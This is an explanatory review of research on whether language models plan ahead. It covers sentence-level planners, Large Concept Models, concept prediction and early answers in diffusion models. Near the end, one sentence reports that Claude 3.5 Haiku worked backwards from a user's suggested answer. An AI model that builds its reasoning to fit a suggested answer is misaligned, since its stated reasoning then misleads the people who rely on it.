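Designers have built some systems to settle structure before wording. In an early example from 2018, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin built a story generator that wrote a short premise and then a story based on it. Later systems replace the written premise with a vector or a category that readers never see.

These systems indirectly test whether ordinary models plan, because a separate planner should add little to a model that already plans well. The comparison is fair only if both systems have a similar number of parameters and use similar amounts of training data and computation, since more of any of these would probably help by itself. A small gain is also ambiguous, because a bad planner would add little even to a model that cannot plan.

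### Choosing the kind of sentence first

Cornille, Moens and Mai (2024), in *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data*, added a planner to existing language models. They had no examples of writers' plans, so they derived some from 285,310 Wikipedia articles:

1. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 1,024 groups. Each group stands for one "writing action", such as giving a person's place of birth or describing part of a plot.
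3. The planner, a separate transformer, reads the vectors of the sentences so far and predicts the next action.
4. Small added layers feed the predicted action into the language model's hidden states while it writes the sentence.

They measured the effect using perplexity, which is $e^{\mathcal{L}}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

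| What the model receives | GPT-2 Small | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no further training | 32.89 | 13.08 |
| The same uninformative action every time | 26.69 | 11.81 |
| The planner's predicted action | 25.55 | 11.46 |
| The true action of the next sentence | 23.92 | 10.99 |

The second row is the right baseline for the planner because that model also trained on the Wikipedia articles. Compared with this baseline, the planner raised the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 4.5 per cent in GPT-2 and 3.1 per cent in OLMo. OLMo, the larger model, benefited less, but the difference is smaller than the raw perplexities suggest.

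The planner chose the right action about a quarter of the time, and the language model wrote the kind of sentence the planner proposed only about 20 per cent of the time, so the predicted actions guided its writing only weakly. When Cornille and colleagues trained GPT-2 with the true actions instead, it followed the planner's predictions about 40 per cent of the time, and its articles had a much more typical sequence of sentence types. But its perplexity rose to 26.94, slightly worse than with the uninformative action. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts another writer's text, so a model that follows a sensible plan of its own can score worse.

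The baseline lacked both the extra parameters of the planner and its sentence encoder and the encoder's earlier training, so some of the gain may have come from these rather than from planning.

Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024), in *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, extended the planner to several sentences and let GPT-2 Small draw on several sampled plans. With ten plans, looking five sentences ahead instead of one lowered perplexity from 25.56 to 25.35, and looking ten ahead lowered it only slightly more, to 25.32. Averaging the plans over five sentences gave 25.49, so much of the benefit depended on the two extra transformers that combined them. With only one sampled plan, the system did worse than the original planner.

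Cornille and colleagues also reported that the planner brought the order of sentence types closer to that of real articles. In the later experiments, this measure showed no clear trend, and Mai and colleagues call it noisy.

GPT-2 Small is also a weak test of whether planners are redundant. Wu, Morris and Levine found that a model of this size gained little from pre-caching on ordinary text, so it may have done little planning of its own for a separate planner to duplicate.

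### Predicting a sentence before its words

Meta's Large Concept Models predict a whole sentence as a vector before writing any of its words. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Concept Models* that current language models lack explicit planning at several levels of abstraction, and that a model with an explicit hierarchy should write more coherent long texts.

Their models use SONAR, the text autoencoder that Pochinkov and colleagues used to decode paragraphs. A transformer predicts the SONAR vector of the next sentence from the vectors of the sentences so far, and SONAR then turns that vector into words. SONAR's developers trained it to translate and reconstruct sentences, so its vectors contain most of a sentence's details. A predicted vector is therefore closer to a finished sentence than to an outline.

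The simplest version is trained to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the next sentence's vector. Suppose a story could continue equally well with a dog running away or falling asleep. The prediction with the lowest average error lies halfway between the two vectors, where there may be no sensible sentence. Image diffusion models produce blurred early estimates for the same reason. To avoid this averaging, other versions start from a noisy vector and denoise it into the vector of one particular sentence.

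Barrault and colleagues compared their 1.6-billion-parameter models with an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter Llama trained on the same data. Each model wrote stories from instructions, and an automatic score rated their coherence from 0 to 1. The squared-error version scored 0.48, two diffusion versions scored 0.94 and 0.97, and the Llama scored 0.98. The Llama's stories also shared the most wording with the reference stories. Predicting sentences first gave no advantage on either measure, even with slightly more parameters.

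A version with 7 billion parameters did better on summaries. On XSum, a set of news articles with very short summaries, its ROUGE-L score was 23.7, compared with 18.2 to 21.2 for Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of about the same size. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. But the model scored only 0.68 for fluency, while the others scored 0.77 to 0.94, and it was the worst at covering the main ideas. Barrault and colleagues suspect that the automatic judges favour text written by language models, because summaries written by people can also score low. That may explain the coverage scores, but probably not the low fluency score, because the human summaries in XSum scored highest for fluency, at 0.99.

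Planning should help more when a model turns a summary into a full article. On one set of articles, the sentence-first model had a lower ROUGE-L score than all three ordinary models, and on the other it beat only Gemma. These results don't suggest that the model plans better, but they are only weak evidence against it, because a good article need not resemble the original.

The fairest test of planning in the study compared two sentence-first models with the same number of parameters and the same underlying texts. One was also trained to mark the end of each paragraph and then predict a one-sentence plan for what should follow. It scored 2.82 out of 5 for coherence, and the other scored 2.74. The difference was statistically significant but only about an eighth of the typical variation between texts. Llama-3.1-8B both wrote the example plans and judged coherence, so the planning model may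 have learned something about what kind of text Llama scores highly.

Later work suggests that the training objective caused much of the weakness of Large Concept Models. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) kept the sentence vectors but decoded each predicted vector into words during training and measured the loss on those words. On simple children's stories, with models of up to 900 million parameters, GPT-4o rated the ordinary language model best. The new sentence-first model came second, well ahead of both types of Large Concept Model tested.

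They also trained 1.3-billion-parameter models to summarise text. On XSum, the new model had a ROUGE-L score of 19.3, compared with 18.9 for the ordinary model and about 12 for the Large Concept Models. On longer summaries, the ordinary model led 18.7 to 16.0. These results come from single training runs, and the sentence-first models had fewer trainable parameters, so the small differences mean little. The large gap between the two kinds of sentence-first model is more informative, because both settle on a sentence before choosing its words.

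### Four tokens at a time

A third design keeps ordinary token prediction and adds a prediction about the next few tokens as a group. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) average the hidden states of every four tokens into a vector called a concept. Their model, ConceptLM, predicts the next concept and adds the prediction to the hidden states it uses to generate tokens. Training penalises errors in both the predicted concepts and the tokens, so the method's purpose is similar to that of multi-token prediction.

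Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch and controlled for size by giving some ordinary models two extra layers, the same number as ConceptLM adds. They also included ContextLM, an earlier model that processes groups of tokens in a similar way but has no explicit target for the next group. These are the perplexities on web text like the training data:

| Size of the original model | Original | With two extra layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
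|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 22.04 | 21.22 | 20.68 | 20.56 |
| 355M | 17.97 | 17.67 | 17.03 | 16.81 |
| 774M | 16.01 | 15.89 | 15.41 | 15.20 |
| 1.5B | 14.99 | 14.94 | 14.60 | 14.40 |

ConceptLM gave the correct token 3 to 5 per cent more probability than an ordinary model with two extra layers, and this advantage did not shrink steadily as the models grew. Extra computation cannot explain the advantage, because ConceptLM's added layers run once every four tokens, while the ordinary model's run at every token.

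However, ContextLM achieved roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the improvement without a target for the next concept. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from processing tokens in groups, which may help the model use the earlier text better. The explicit target raises the probability per token by only about 1 per cent.

The GPT-2 models also trained on 8 billion tokens, which is very little for the largest model. Liu and colleagues trained smaller Pythia models on 300 billion tokens, and the advantage over the original model fell from 22 per cent at 70 million parameters to 2 per cent at 410 million. Those comparisons did not include a version with extra layers, which would matter most for the smallest model. When they adapted an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it scored an average of 0.4 points higher on four benchmarks than an ordinary version.

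### What the gains imply about ordinary models

The matched GPT-2 results are the best evidence that ordinary models could make more use of upcoming text than they do. If a model already represented the next few tokens as well as possible and used that information fully, predicting them separately should not have helped. But the benefit was small, and the predictions covered only four tokens, which is shorter than most lines of verse.

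As with the myopia gap, a small average gain could hide a large benefit at a few tokens. Reporting gains separately for the first words of sentences, or for words such as "an" that depend on a later word, would help show whether it does.

None of these studies tested a model that researchers had independently found to plan. Gemma-3-27B stores a couplet's rhyme at the line break, while Qwen-3 retrieves it late in the second line. If a planner adds less to a model that already plans, then giving both models a planner that proposes rhymes should improve the early words of the second line more in Qwen-3.

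### Filling in masked words

Diffusion language models have no separate planner, but they can fill in words in almost any order. The model starts with the prompt followed by mask tokens. At each step, it predicts a word for every masked position. The software keeps some of the predictions, masks the rest again, and runs the model on the partly filled text. Every position can attend to both earlier and later positions, so the model can write an answer before it fills in the reasoning that precedes it in the text.

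The software may keep the predictions in which the model is most confident, or choose positions at random. To reduce the masked share of the text from $t$ to $s$ at random, it fills each masked position with probability

$$\frac{t-s}{t}$$

A step from 80 to 60 per cent masked, for example, fills a quarter of the masked positions. The software can also divide the text into blocks and finish each one before starting the next. According to *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules* (2025), the model LLaDA works in blocks, while Dream often treats the whole remaining text as a single block.

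In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tracked when the right answer first became LLaDA-8B's top guess on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They allowed 256 tokens for each response and counted only runs that ended with the right answer.

| Order of filling | Right by a quarter of the steps | Right by half of the steps |
|---|---|---|
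| Most confident first, in blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" added near the end | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random, in one block of 256 | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" added | 94.6% | – |

The block size changed along with the order, so random order may not explain all of the difference between 24.2 and 97.2 per cent. With blocks of 32, the model has to finish the early part of its response before it can fix any words in the later part. Even the 24.2 per cent may include answers that needed no foresight, since a solution that fills only half of the 256 positions is complete by the halfway point.

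The figures for random order probably overstate how often the model has the answer early. The software may lock in the answer at any step. If it locks in a wrong guess early, the run usually ends wrong and is not counted. Runs with a correct early guess remain, which raises the percentage. The study also recorded the first time the right answer appeared, even if another guess replaced it for a while. By the halfway point, half of the words are already visible, perhaps including the last line of the calculation.

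The high rate at a quarter of the steps is still notable because most of the reasoning is missing at that point. It resembles the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found in reasoning models on easy questions. To compare the two fairly, we would need to know which problems LLaDA can solve without written reasoning.

Li and colleagues also used the early answers to save time. Their method, Prophet, measures the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens at each position in the answer. When the average gap is large enough, Prophet fills every remaining mask at once. The required gap is largest at the start, when a mistake is most likely. Prophet cut the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4 with little loss of accuracy, so many of the later steps do not affect the answer. The earlier steps might still have been necessary, since the model could have written the important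 calculations before Prophet filled in the rest.

In Li and colleagues' worked example, most words in the reasoning changed several times before the software fixed them, while the answer changed much less and settled earlier. *Just on Time* (2026) also starts from the observation that predictions often settle well before the last step. Its method fixes each word separately once the prediction for that word seems stable.

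Training did not impose this order, because masking hides answers and other words alike, whereas noise in a picture hides fine details first. The early answers could therefore reflect something the model has learned about solving problems. A simpler explanation is that a numerical answer has one correct form, while the reasoning can be worded in many ways. If the model switches between "so" and "therefore", or moves a phrase by one position, its predictions change but the content stays the same. Grouping predictions by meaning would show whether the steps of the argument, and not just their wording, settle after the answer.

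Even a stable early answer may not guide the reasoning. The software discards a guess when it masks that position again, so the guess can influence other words only within a single pass, unless the software keeps it or the model makes it again. Researchers could test its influence by fixing a wrong answer in place early and checking whether the model writes reasoning that leads to it. In similar experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer.

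### Pictures in rows or from coarse to fine

Some image generators represent a picture as a grid of tokens and write them in a fixed order, usually row by row from the top left. Like language models, they cannot revise a token after writing it. VAR, which Tian and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses next-scale prediction instead. It first predicts a tiny grid that covers the whole picture, then a series of finer grids, producing all the tokens in each grid at once.

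VAR generates the layout before the details because its designers defined the sequence that way. Decoding a layout from its first grids would therefore be weak evidence that a model can learn to plan one. The row-by-row generator is a better test, because nothing in its design represents the bottom of the picture when it generates the top. To draw a standing giraffe, for example, it has to place the head high enough to leave room for the legs.

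The model might put a giraffe's head near the top only because most giraffes in its training pictures have their heads there. To distinguish this from planning, researchers could keep the prompt the same but replace the hidden states before the first row with those from a picture of a giraffe lying down. If the head then appeared lower, the model would have used information about the body to place the head before drawing either.
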